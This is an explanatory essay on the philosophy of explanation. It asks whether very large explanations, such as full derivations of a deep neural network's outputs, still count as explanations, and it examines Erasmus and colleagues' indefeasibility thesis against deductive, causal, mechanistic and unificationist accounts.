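# Whether the size of an explanation affects how well it explains, with deep neural networks as the test case

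## What it means for an explanation to be large

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or is so. The modern philosophical debate about what makes such an answer succeed began in 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing a description of it from laws of nature and facts about the situation. One dispute in that debate is whether an explanation becomes worse, or stops being an explanation, once it runs to millions of statements. Deep neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots, are a good test case. A computer derives each output of such a network from a list of numbers, and anyone who has the list can repeat the derivation. But the list may hold billions of numbers, too many for anyone to read.

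*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses the example of a steel bearing that moves across a flat table because someone has brought a magnet close to it, and magnetic fields attract ferrous metals. Philosophers call the thing to be explained, here the bearing's movement, the *explanandum*. The statements that explain it, here the law about ferrous metals and the fact about the magnet, are the *explanans*. In this case, the explanandum follows deductively from the explanans. Both the explanans and the explanandum can grow. A physicist could add the magnet's initial distance, the table's friction and the laws of motion to the explanans. The explanandum grows if someone asks why the bearing took the exact path it did, or why any bearing moves near any magnet.

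Someone who complains that an explanation is too large may mean that it isn't an explanation, that it is a poor one, or that nobody can grasp it. These complaints are independent. "The bearing moved because it is fond of magnets" is easy to grasp but explains nothing. If the physicist adds the colour of the table to the explanans, the deduction is still valid, so by Hempel's standard it is still an explanation, but a worse one. Writing the original explanation in Finnish makes it no worse, but a reader who doesn't know Finnish can't understand it. Erasmus and colleagues' argument depends on separating these complaints. Philosophers who hold that an explanation succeeds only when it gives its audience understanding deny that the complaints can be separated so cleanly.

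### A network with nine parameters

A neural network consists of simple computing units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. In most units a fixed rule then transforms the total, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. The weights and biases together are the network's *parameters*, though many writers loosely call all of them weights. A training procedure normally sets these numbers, rather than an engineer. It starts from small random values and gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. After training, the parameters and the layout of the units determine what the network computes for every possible input.

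Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, which compute

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The output is h1 − 2·h2. The formulas show only some of the nine parameters, because several equal 1 or 0. Four weights, all equal to 1, connect the two inputs to the two hidden units. The hidden units have biases of 0 and −1. The output unit has weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0.

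| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first four rows of the table fit a short summary: the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that no single unit can compute it (Jurafsky and Martin 2024, *Neural Networks*). The hidden layer turns the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) into the same pair of hidden values, (1, 0), so that one more unit can compute the output.

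Suppose we want to explain why the network outputs 1 for the input (0, 1). The full calculation explains this, and so, in some sense, does the summary, which is far shorter and needs no arithmetic. But only the calculation explains the last row of the table, where both inputs are 0.5 and the output is again 1. The summary applies only to inputs of 0 and 1, and extending it to other values can give a wrong answer. For (1, 0.5), exactly one input is 1, but the output is 0.5. The summary is short partly because it covers only four of the infinitely many possible inputs.

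A short explanation does not always lose this much. Both hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs, and algebra shows that the output is 1 exactly when the inputs add up to 1. That statement is as short as the summary and holds for every input, but it does not give the output for other sums. Giving those outputs takes a longer explanation. The output is 0 for negative sums, equals the sum for sums between 0 and 1, and equals 2 minus the sum for larger sums.

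It helps that the nine numbers are clean whole numbers. Goodfellow and colleagues picked them by hand, and they warn that training would usually not produce such tidy values. Many other lists of nine numbers give the same function. For example, doubling the weights into the first hidden unit and halving the weight out of it changes no output. A trained network could therefore compute exactly the same function with parameters that look random.

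### Measures of size

People who argue about large explanations often switch between several quantities while calling each of them size. The simplest is the number of premises. Deducing the output for (0, 1) takes about a dozen premises: the nine parameter values, the two input values, and a statement of how the units connect and what they compute. But a writer could join them all with "and" to make one premise, so the count means little unless everyone agrees on how to divide up the statements.

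The number of parameters does not depend on punctuation, but it can greatly overstate how much there is to describe. Adding a thousand hidden units to the small network, with the weights that lead out of them set to 0, leaves every output unchanged. Yet each new unit brings four parameters (two weights in, a bias and a weight out), so the network now has 4,009.

Description length, the number of symbols needed to state something in full in a fixed language, corrects for this. One short sentence describes the thousand idle units, but four thousand parameters that follow no pattern would have to be listed one by one. Of all the measures, description length is the closest to what people seem to mean when they call an explanation long. It is also the hardest to determine, because there may be a pattern that nobody has noticed.

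An explanation's size can also be measured by its number of computing steps. The nine-parameter network needs fourteen for each output: six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with zero. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) points out that the size of a model and the work behind a single prediction can differ. His example is the decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a sequence of questions. A tree twenty yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million end points, yet any one case passes through only twenty questions. A reader can learn why one applicant was refused from those twenty answers, but needs the whole tree to understand how applicants are sorted in general.

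Premises, parameters and description length, as used so far, measure the explanans. Computing steps measure the derivation that leads from the explanans to the explanandum, and it does no harm to count them on the side of the explanans too. The range of cases covered is different, because it belongs to the explanandum. "The network outputs 1 for (0, 1)" is a narrow explanandum, its behaviour on the four inputs made of 0s and 1s is a wider one, and its behaviour on all pairs of numbers is the widest. (Description length can also apply to the explanandum, as when someone asks why a chatbot wrote a particular ten-page answer.)

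When a derivation explains a neural network's behaviour, the network's parameters belong to the explanans, because the derivation uses them as premises. The explanandum is often tiny, even for a network with a billion parameters, such as the fact that the program put a particular picture in a particular category. A wider explanandum may call for a larger explanans, so it is unfair to prefer the shorter of two explanations without checking that they cover the same cases.

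### From nine numbers to a trillion

ResNet-18 is a widely used network for classifying images, with eighteen layers, and is small by present standards. The standard version sorts pictures into a thousand categories. According to PyTorch's *resnet18* documentation, it has 11,689,512 parameters and fits in a file of 44.7 megabytes. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a medical system that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built on this design to grade the density of breast tissue in mammograms. In clinical use, its grades agreed with the experts' in 90 per cent of cases across four categories. A network with four categories instead of a thousand needs about half a million fewer parameters, but that still leaves about 11 million, too many for a person to read.

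Reading the standard list of parameters aloud at one number a second would take about 135 days without a pause. Following the calculation for a single picture at one operation a second would take 57 years. PyTorch puts the calculation at 1.81 billion operations, and Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet18.a1_in1k*, which describes a version of the same network, shows that each operation is a multiplication together with an addition. The operations outnumber the parameters by about 155 to 1 because most of the layers apply the same weights repeatedly at different places in the picture.

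Lipton describes a strict test of transparency in which a person must be able to do every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but says human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. The nine-parameter network passes because a person can do its calculations in under a minute, while ResNet-18 fails under any interpretation of "reasonable".

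Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are tens of thousands of times larger still. Mistral (2026), a French company, reports that its Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters. It has made the parameters public, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Anyone with enough storage can download the full list, but reading it at one parameter a second would take about 33,000 years.

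Mistral Large 4 also has more than one relevant size. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which means that its parameters are divided into many groups and it uses only some of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Mistral puts the number in use at 52 billion, about a twentieth of the total. A long answer may draw on different groups at different points, in which case the explanans for the whole answer is larger than the explanans for a single token.

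### The supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

People want explanations of such systems partly because the systems affect them. If a bank's program turns down a loan applicant, the applicant may want to contest a mistaken premise or do better next time. Doctors and engineers want explanations so they can catch errors. Lipton mentions a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively.

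The present dispute grew out of a worry that this demand conflicts with the demand for accuracy. Erasmus and colleagues set out the reasoning. Many of the tasks given to medical AI are so complicated that only a highly complex network does them accurately, and highly complex networks are supposedly less explainable. If nobody can explain a system's outputs, nobody can judge whether to trust it. So the more accurate a system is, the less anyone can tell whether it deserves trust, which is odd, because accuracy ought to count in a system's favour.

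Accuracy sometimes requires complexity, and exclusive or is a small example. When Goodfellow and colleagues fit a model without a hidden layer to the four inputs, the best it can do is output 0.5 every time. That model has only three parameters and is easy to understand, but it is useless. A network with six more parameters gets every output exactly right. People can still understand a network with nine parameters, so added complexity does not always make a model opaque. Complexity is also not always necessary, since the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that simpler models sometimes match complex ones on the same task.

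Some of those who accept the trade-off would give up accuracy for simplicity. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a comparatively simple statistical method. Others look for techniques that make complex networks more explainable. A third group is not troubled by the trade-off, arguing that human decision-makers are no easier to understand and people trust them anyway.

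The meaning of the trade-off depends on what "complex" and "explainable" mean. Lipton observes that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so the contrast is not simply between neural networks and older methods. Erasmus and colleagues think the word "explainable" has misled people. They defend what they call the indefeasibility thesis, that making the explanation of a phenomenon more complex does not make the phenomenon any less explainable, and conclude that if accuracy trades off against anything, it is against understanding.

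Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this division of terms rather stipulative. They argue that computer scientists work hard at explainability, which would be strange if every network already had it. Nor do these researchers seem to start with an explanation and try to make it easier; they want to understand the model itself. Beisbart and Räz would therefore define explainability in terms of understanding and keep the old name for the trade-off. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects how we describe a hospital that has the full list of its classifier's parameters when no one on the staff can say why a given mammogram came out as "dense". On the view of Erasmus and colleagues, the list can supply an explanation that nobody there understands. Beisbart and Räz would say that the hospital still lacks the understanding that explainability was supposed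 to mean.

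## The view that complexity never stops something from being an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues base their view of the hospital's list on the indefeasibility thesis, which they state in two ways. The first is that the features that make something an explanation are "invariant with respect to the complexity of ...". The second is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not entail that the phenomenon is any less explainable.

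The claim that complexity never stops something from being an explanation is not quite the same as the claim that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. An argument either is an explanation or isn't, but people call some events more explainable than others, and often mean that somebody can explain them. A murder that left no evidence has an explanation, but a detective might well call it unexplainable. Erasmus and colleagues connect the two claims by treating a phenomenon as explainable whenever an explanation of it exists. The claim about explainability is easy to satisfy when a short explanation is available, because writing a longer one doesn't remove the short one. It becomes a bold claim only when the long explanation is the only one anybody has, which is roughly the situation with large neural networks.

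Neither version of the thesis is about how good an explanation is, and the paper accepts that extra complexity can make one less preferable, harder to understand or simply bad. It anticipates the objection that the thesis admits too many unsatisfying explanations, and replies that science produces plenty of those anyway and then improves them. A critic later objected that the paper had left out Philip Kitcher's account, on which to explain is to derive many phenomena from few patterns of argument. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) responded in *Interpretability and Unification*, conceding that adding a description of a network can make a set of explanations less unified but insisting that unimpressive explanations are still explanations.

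### Four accounts of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues argue for the thesis using four accounts of explanation that philosophers of science have proposed since 1948. On all four, some process, such as a deduction, connects the explanans to the explanandum. For each account, they take an explanation that meets its definition, enlarge the explanans, and check that the definition still applies.

The oldest is Hempel and Oppenheim's *deductive-nomological* account ("nomological" means "involving laws"). The premises must be true, the explanandum must follow from them by deduction, and at least one premise must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. In the case of the steel bearing, suppose someone replaces the law about ferrous metals with several more detailed ones, about magnetic force on a volume of metal and about motion, which together entail it. Whatever followed from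 the original law also follows from its replacements:

If L1, …, Ln entail L, and L together with E entails x, then L1, …, Ln together with E entail x.

Here L is the original law, E the observations and x the bearing's movement. Someone could also make the observations more precise and add whatever laws are needed to use them. The number of premises makes no difference, because adding premises never makes a valid deduction invalid.

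A single false premise ruins an explanation, whether it is long or short. A longer explanation has more premises that could be false, but if one of them is, the false premise is at fault, not the length.

Hempel added the *inductive-statistical* account for events that laws make only probable. It combines a statistical law with facts about the case, and the explanandum follows with some degree of probability. In the paper's example, a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast cancer, explains why a patient has the disease. Suppose the magnet in the bearing example is an electromagnet with a loose wire, and it moves the bearing in 95 trials out of 100. That figure, and the fact that someone switched the magnet on, explain why the bearing moved. Suppose we then learn that the day was damp, and that the magnet works in only 30 trials out of 100 on damp days. The larger explanans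 now gives the movement a probability of 30 per cent.

Erasmus and colleagues hold that the explanation has become less successful, but that the inference is of the same kind and the movement is no less explainable. This is the weakest of their four arguments. Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that Hempel required the probability to be very high, so that one could have expected the event. Thirty per cent is far too low. Erasmus and colleagues' own description of the account is also a problem for the argument, because it allows that a mutation associated with a lower probability of cancer could not explain a patient's cancer.

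So adding information to an inductive-statistical explanation can stop it from being an explanation. Whether it does depends on the content of the new facts, not their number. If we had instead discovered that a technician taped the wire that morning, the probability might have risen to 99 per cent. The thesis therefore holds as a claim about size alone, but not as the claim that no true and relevant addition can ever turn an explanation into something else.

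Wesley Salmon proposed the *causal-mechanical* account in 1984. He held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, which means citing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process carries its own structure, or a mark made on it, continuously through space and time. A rolling bearing is a causal process because a scratch on it travels with it. Its shadow is not, because a bump in the table may distort the shadow at one spot, but the distortion disappears as the shadow moves on. A causal interaction occurs when two processes meet and at least one is different afterwards, as the bearing is when it enters the magnet's field. Adding finer detail, such as the bearing's contact with each part of the table or its effect on the surrounding air, makes the explanation harder to follow. But it still cites causes of the movement, and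 Salmon set no limit on how many an explanation may cite.

The *new mechanist* account is a family of views that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver, William Bechtel and others developed from about 2000. On these views, an explanation identifies the *entities* and *activities* that regularly bring a phenomenon about, from set-up to finish and without gaps. Textbook diagrams of protein synthesis are the standard example, with ribosomes and RNA molecules as entities and binding as one of the activities. For the bearing, the entities are the magnet, the bearing and the table, and the activities are attracting and rolling. A physicist could add that tiny magnetised regions inside the steel turn to line up with the field. In the paper's words, "Complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less". A mechanism whose parts behave randomly may be hard to discover or describe, but it is still a mechanism.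 On this account, a gap disqualifies an explanation but surplus detail does not, so it is riskier to include too little than too much.

None of the four definitions limits the size of an explanation, but how much this proves depends on whether the definitions are complete. A philosopher who thinks an explanation must be economical, or must have an audience that can use it, will object to the definitions before anyone adds premises. The bearing also differs from a neural network. Each of the four arguments starts with a small explanation that already works and then enlarges it. A large network offers no small explanation to start from, so Erasmus and colleagues also have to show directly that its outputs meet the definitions.

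### Explaining a breast-density grade

They do this with the ResNet-18 system for grading mammograms. Dense breast tissue is a marker of cancer risk and can make cancers harder to detect, and radiologists vary widely in how they assess density. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) reports that laws in 38 American states then required clinics to notify patients who had dense tissue. A patient or doctor could therefore have good reason to ask why the system gave a particular grade.

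The system sorts breast tissue into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. Its developers trained it on 41,479 of 58,894 mammograms, which came from 39,272 women and were taken between January 2009 and May 2011. On mammograms held back for testing, the system agreed with the original radiologist in 77 per cent of cases across the four categories, and in 87 per cent when choosing only between dense and non-dense. In the clinic, the figures were 90 and 94 per cent.

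The rise doesn't show that the system had improved. In the developers' own report, *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2019), the clinical figures come from eight radiologists who reviewed 10,763 mammograms that the system had assessed. They accepted its choice between dense and non-dense in 10,149 cases. A radiologist may accept a suggested grade in a borderline case and yet have chosen another without the suggestion, so the 77 per cent is better evidence of independent agreement. (The report also puts the test set at 8,677 mammograms, where Erasmus and colleagues print 8,977.)

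How often the system is right, however, hardly matters for the indefeasibility thesis. The fact to be explained is that the system gave a certain grade, and a wrong grade follows from the parameters just as strictly as a correct one. A doctor who has a complete explanation of the grade may still not know whether to believe it.

Suppose the system grades a mammogram as "dense". The premises of a deductive-nomological explanation are the network's layout, all its weights, the numbers that represent the image, and a rule that the system picks the category with the highest probability. The deduction is the calculation itself, which ranks "dense" first. The paper also lists the output value as a premise, which looks like a slip, since a deduction that starts from its own conclusion explains nothing. Without that premise, the deduction still works. The deduction has the same form as the one for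 the nine-parameter network but is vastly longer.

The inductive-statistical account does not explain the grade given to this mammogram. Erasmus and colleagues use it instead to explain the system's accuracy, treating details of the training procedure as the statistical laws and the training data as the facts. As Páez objects, that is a different explanandum, so someone who asks why the mammogram was graded "dense" learns only why the system is usually right.

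On the causal-mechanical account, the causal processes are the entry of the image into the first layer and the operations of the later layers, and the causal interactions are the signals that pass between units. A new mechanist could describe the mechanism as a single box that takes in an image and puts out a grade, as a network of units and signals, or as the electronic circuits of the computer. Erasmus and colleagues prefer the units and signals. Researchers usually stop describing a mechanism at a level that their field regards as unproblematic, and there is no sign that the grade depends on peculiarities of the circuits. Explaining the network is in one respect easier than explaining a brain, because artificial units have no chemistry to account for.

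The paper calls all of these "explanation-sketches", Hempel's term for an outline that someone would still have to fill in. It claims that they can be filled in, which is hard to deny for the deduction, since a computer does the whole calculation whenever it grades a mammogram.

More recent work also distinguishes being an explanation from being a good one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers have complete access to a network's weights and calculations and still don't understand the network. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), classes a full trace of the computation, which it calls the "straightforward explanation", as a valid, causal and mechanistic explanation, but not a good one. Size is part of the problem, but the trace also treats every input independently, so it doesn't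 show anything that two dense mammograms have in common.

One worry specific to mechanistic explanations is that some systems may not divide into parts that can be studied separately. Bechtel and Robert Richardson raised this problem for biology, where the parts of a system can interact so heavily that no part has a clear function of its own. Erasmus and colleagues reply that, even if the worry holds for other systems, it does not apply to neural networks, because any network can be described as units that pass signals from layer to layer. Some networks feed their outputs back in as inputs, but this loop can always be unrolled by drawing a new copy of the units for each pass.

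This shows that a network has parts and that someone could state what each of them does, but not that the statements add up to an account of how the whole works. In the nine-parameter network, neither hidden unit computes exclusive or, and their formulas mean little until one sees that the output unit subtracts twice the second unit's output from the first's. A person can see that with two hidden units, but not with many thousands. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly complain that recent research on explaining AI divides systems up without showing how they work as a whole. *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* describes growing complexity as a challenge for any approach that only takes networks apart, and proposes supplementing it with explanations based on a network's topological properties, such as the overall pattern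 of its connections. Defenders of the indefeasibility thesis can accept both criticisms, because they have to maintain only that a unit-by-unit description is a mechanism, however little it helps.

### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus and colleagues reject an easier defence of the thesis, which relies on the *ontic* conception of explanation. On this conception, which Craver has defended, explanations are things in the world rather than descriptions of them. The magnet and its field explain the bearing's movement by producing it. Such explanations cannot be too long, or even good or bad; they simply exist, so every network would automatically be explainable. Erasmus and colleagues think this makes the thesis true but irrelevant. Nobody who asks a hospital to explain a grade would be satisfied to hear that the network itself is the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues therefore treat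 explanations as texts of the kind that researchers give one another. A text counts as an explanation if it represents the world accurately in one of the four ways, whether or not it gives anyone understanding.

They still have to show that understanding is distinct from explanation. They draw on recent work on understanding by Henk de Regt, Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa, and find that all three agree on two points. To understand a phenomenon, a person must have an explanation of it, and must also have something that the explanation alone cannot supply. For de Regt this is a theory that the scientist finds intelligible, for Strevens a psychological state of grasping the explanation, and for Khalifa a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge.

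Even if understanding requires an explanation, a lack of understanding does not show that there is no explanation. Someone who argues "nobody understands why the network gave this grade, so there is no explanation" is assuming the reverse, that an explanation requires understanding.

Erasmus and colleagues are right that the claim "understanding requires an explanation" doesn't imply that every explanation must be understandable to somebody. But both claims could still be true. Similarly, the fact that a triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles doesn't by itself imply the converse, yet the converse is also true. To refute the claim that every explanation must be understandable, one would need an explanation that no possible reader could understand.

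The paper does describe explanations that a particular person fails to understand. An engineer may follow an account of a network that means nothing to a radiologist or a patient, and students can often give an explanation before they grasp it. But in these cases the engineer or the students' teacher understands the explanation. A philosopher who thinks that explanations need an audience can accept these cases and require only that some reader with enough skill and time could follow the text.

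The derivation of a mammogram's grade might be an explanation that no human reader could understand. But whether it is an explanation at all is disputed, so it can't serve as the counterexample without further argument. That argument has to come from the four accounts, whose definitions don't mention a reader. Defenders of pragmatic accounts think this omission is a mistake.

### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

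If explanations of networks exist but people can't understand them, the remaining task is to turn them into explanations that people can understand. Erasmus and colleagues call this *interpretation*. It produces a new explanation from an existing one and shows how the two are related. It succeeds if the person who needs the new explanation finds it easier to understand, so an interpretation that works for an engineer may fail for a patient. Erasmus and colleagues suggest that demands for simple models come partly from trying to satisfy everyone at once. A hospital might be able to keep a complex and accurate network if it interprets the network for a specific user. They sort interpretations by three distinctions.

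An interpretation can be *total* or *partial*. A total interpretation changes the explanans, the explanandum and the process that connects them. Suppose an explanation of the breast-density grades mentions a variable v throughout, and a user then learns that v stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray. Replacing v with those words changes every part of the explanation, including the thing it explains. A partial interpretation keeps the explanandum the same. For example, the four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match, and its known proofs rely on a computer for many steps. A shorter deduction of the theorem from the same premises would be a partial interpretation.

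A new explanation is *local*, relative to the original, if it explains only a subset of what the original explains. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is a complete and much simpler explanation. By the same definition, the exclusive-or summary of the nine-parameter network is local relative to the full calculation. Methods such as LIME produce local explanations by fitting a simple model to a network's behaviour on inputs close to a chosen one. For a mammogram, this can show roughly which pixels led to the grade. An explanation is *global* if it keeps the whole range of cases, as when an engineer trains a decision tree to imitate a network on all its inputs.

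That tree is also an *approximative* interpretation. If f(x) is the network's output for an input x and g(x) is the tree's, one can measure how well they match by summing the squared difference (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs. The engineer can run the network on as many inputs as necessary and train the tree on the results. An *isomorphic* interpretation reproduces the original exactly in a different form. For example, one could replace the weights and units of the nine-parameter network with the rule that gives the output directly from the sum of the inputs. An exact restatement can help because equivalent models aren't necessarily equally easy to understand.

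Approximation is hard to reconcile with the deductive-nomological account, which requires true premises. A tree that matches a network only most of the time is not a true description of it. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the explanandum has changed too. The tree's output for a mammogram, together with the largest amount by which the tree can differ from the network, implies that the network's output lies within a certain range. This deduction is sound, but it tells a doctor only why the score fell within that range, which is easier to explain than why the network gave that exact score.

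Size is also a problem for the interpretations themselves. Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton found in 2017 that decision trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large. An engineer can limit the depth of the tree, but then it matches the network less closely. Erasmus and colleagues accept that this is a real trade-off between accuracy and understanding. As the tree becomes more accurate, the benefit of approximating the network shrinks until the tree's only advantage is that people may be more comfortable with trees than with networks.

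## The view that fewer principles explain more

Under the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues examined, each explanation is judged on its own. Unificationists think this is a mistake because scientists explain things by deriving many facts from few principles, so examining a single argument can't show whether it explains its conclusion. On this view, an explanation is better when the explanans contains fewer principles and the explanandum covers more facts.

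### Fewer facts to take as given

The modern version of the view began as a criticism of Hempel. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, pointed out that a deduction can give someone good reason to expect an event without helping them understand why it happens. For example, a falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it.

Friedman's own proposal starts from the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can deduce from it that gases approximately obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory explained only this law, he argues, we would have replaced one brute fact with another. But from the same laws of mechanics, physicists can also deduce how fast gases diffuse, how much heat it takes to warm them, how planets orbit and how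 a stone falls. We understand the world better because we have fewer independent facts to take as given.

To make this precise, Friedman had to say what counts as one fact. This is hard for the same reason that counting premises is hard, which is that anyone can join four laws with "and". He looked at the grounds for accepting each statement. Someone could have enough evidence for one of the four laws without having enough for all of them, so the conjunction contains four. A law counts as one if nobody can split it into parts that people could accept separately in this way. Friedman's test for explanation considers all the consequences of a law that we could accept independently of it. The law explains them if adding it lowers the number of single laws we need to state the whole collection. The laws of mechanics pass this test, but the conjunction fails because we need four laws with or without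 it.

Under Friedman's first version of the definition, adding an irrelevant law to a good explanation would have stopped it from explaining anything. He saw no reason why it should, so he changed the definition to let a set of laws explain something whenever one independent part of the set does. A unificationist can therefore agree with Erasmus and colleagues that adding irrelevant material does not destroy an explanation.

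### Argument patterns and the explanatory store

Philip Kitcher found technical faults in Friedman's definition and changed what it counts. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed a version of the view that he thought could overcome the main difficulties of Hempel's account, and he worked it out in detail in 1989, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*. He counts *argument patterns*, which are reusable forms of derivation. Newtonian mechanics supplies a simple one:

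1. Body *a* has mass *m*.
2. The total force on *a* is *F*.
3. Force equals mass times acceleration.
4. So the acceleration of *a* is *F*/*m*.

The letters are blanks, and a pattern includes *filling instructions* for them. Here, a physicist must replace *a* with the name of a body, *m* with its mass and *F* with an expression for the force on it, such as the one in Newton's law of gravitation. The last component is a *classification*, which records that lines 1 to 3 are premises and that line 4 follows from them by algebra.

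When the blanks are filled in for a stone near the ground, the pattern gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second, so the stone falls 4.9 metres in its first second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so the Moon's acceleration is about 3,600 times smaller, and it falls towards the Earth by about 1.4 millimetres each second. That is just enough to keep it in its orbit. With the blanks filled in differently, the same few lines give the paths of cannonballs and comets and the rise of the tides.

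Kitcher also requires patterns to be *stringent*, meaning that they strictly limit what can fill their blanks, so that the arguments that fit a pattern really resemble one another. The Newtonian pattern is stringent because its blanks can be filled only with masses, forces and bodies. Without this requirement, the best way to derive as much as possible from as few patterns as possible would be to use the single pattern "*P*, therefore *P*", which yields every accepted statement but explains none of them.

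Kitcher then considers everything that scientists accept at a given time, and the rival sets of derivations that derive some of it from the rest. Each set must be complete, so if it uses a pattern to explain the orbit of Mars, it must also apply that pattern to Venus. One set unifies better than another if it yields more conclusions, has more stringent patterns or needs fewer patterns. The set that does best overall is the *explanatory store*. Kitcher gives no rule for weighing the three criteria, and he allows that for some possible bodies of belief there may be no definite best set.

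Kitcher uses the store to answer an old counterexample to Hempel. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this salt did, but the spell doesn't explain it. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but Kitcher rejects it as an explanation because chemists already have a pattern, about molecules and the bonds between them, that covers both hexed and unhexed salt. Someone who accepts the magical argument must either drop the chemical pattern and fail to explain why unhexed salt dissolves, or keep both and have one more pattern than necessary.

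Kitcher handles a second counterexample in the same way. We can deduce a tower's height from the length of its shadow and the sun's elevation, although the shadow doesn't explain the height. The usual pattern derives an object's size from how it formed and what has happened to it since, and this also works for objects that cast no shadow. Barnes argues in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* that Kitcher's account still can't capture why explanations run in only one direction, and that unifying power alone can't determine whether an argument explains. If Barnes is right, low unifying power isn't enough to show that a network's outputs have no explanation.

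Kitcher's criteria favour explanations that derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument, but they do not count length against an explanation. One of his examples, a pattern from molecular genetics, has blanks for the DNA sequences of all the relevant gene variants and for the genetic make-up of every individual in a family tree. Filling them in could take hundreds of pages, and the result would still follow a single pattern.

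### Does the breast-density network fail the test?

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (ANNs are artificial neural networks), Prasetya (2022) grants that the indefeasibility thesis holds on the other four accounts but argues that it is false on the unificationist account, because a larger explanans makes an explanation less unifying and therefore less explanatory. Only some kinds of complexity have this effect. The Schrödinger equation takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, but that difficulty doesn't make it less explanatory.

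Prasetya holds that explanation on this account comes in degrees. Any exact limit on the number of principles would be arbitrary, but some cases lie clearly on one side. Prasetya considers the breast-density network a clear failure. It does well on stringency, because only numbers that represent the pixels of an image may go in the blanks. It does badly on range, because its outputs concern only breast tissue. It also does badly on the number of principles, because Prasetya treats the information about each weight as a separate schematic premise, and the network has millions of weights. Prasetya concludes that the network gives us no unifying explanation unless someone finds a few principles from which all the weights follow, and that the same goes for AI systems in general.

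The weakest step is the count of principles, because Kitcher counts patterns, not premises. One pattern could cover a single unit: its inputs are such-and-such, its weights and bias are such-and-such, so its output is such-and-such. The weights fill blanks in this pattern, just as masses do in Newton's. We can derive every output of the nine-parameter network by applying this pattern repeatedly. A few more patterns would cover the other operations in ResNet-18 and in many other networks. The 11 million weights therefore add nothing to the number of patterns. The range of conclusions includes what all these networks do with all their inputs, not just the grades that one of them gives to mammograms.

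Kitcher's stated aim is to reduce the number of *types* of brute fact, and the weights all seem to be of one type, although a unificationist might answer that they are still 11 million facts that we have to take as given. Kitcher forbids merging unrelated patterns by means of artificial predicates, such as "is hexed, or is unhexed and has the molecular structure of salt", but the predicate "has a weight of 0.3" is not artificial. So Prasetya's conclusion needs a stricter way of telling patterns apart than Kitcher supplies. It fits Friedman's way of counting better, although Friedman's definition concerns laws of nature and not particular facts about one machine.

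### Does a less unifying derivation still explain?

Erasmus and Brunet instead concede the point about unity but argue that the network's derivations remain explanations on Kitcher's own terms. If extra detail pushes a derivation out of the set that best unifies what scientists believe, the derivation then belongs to another set that unifies those beliefs less. In their view, that is enough for a unificationist to accept it as an explanation, even if it does less for our understanding.

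Kitcher's text does not support this. He writes that successful explanations "earn that title because they belong to" the explanatory store, and that a derivation must belong to the store to count as an acceptable ideal explanation. The store is the set that best unifies our beliefs, not any set that unifies them to some extent. The salt example shows why he needs this restriction. The magical argument belongs to a set that unifies our beliefs fairly well, which is the ordinary store plus one superfluous pattern. If belonging to such a set were enough, the spell would explain why the salt dissolved, and Kitcher's solution would fail.

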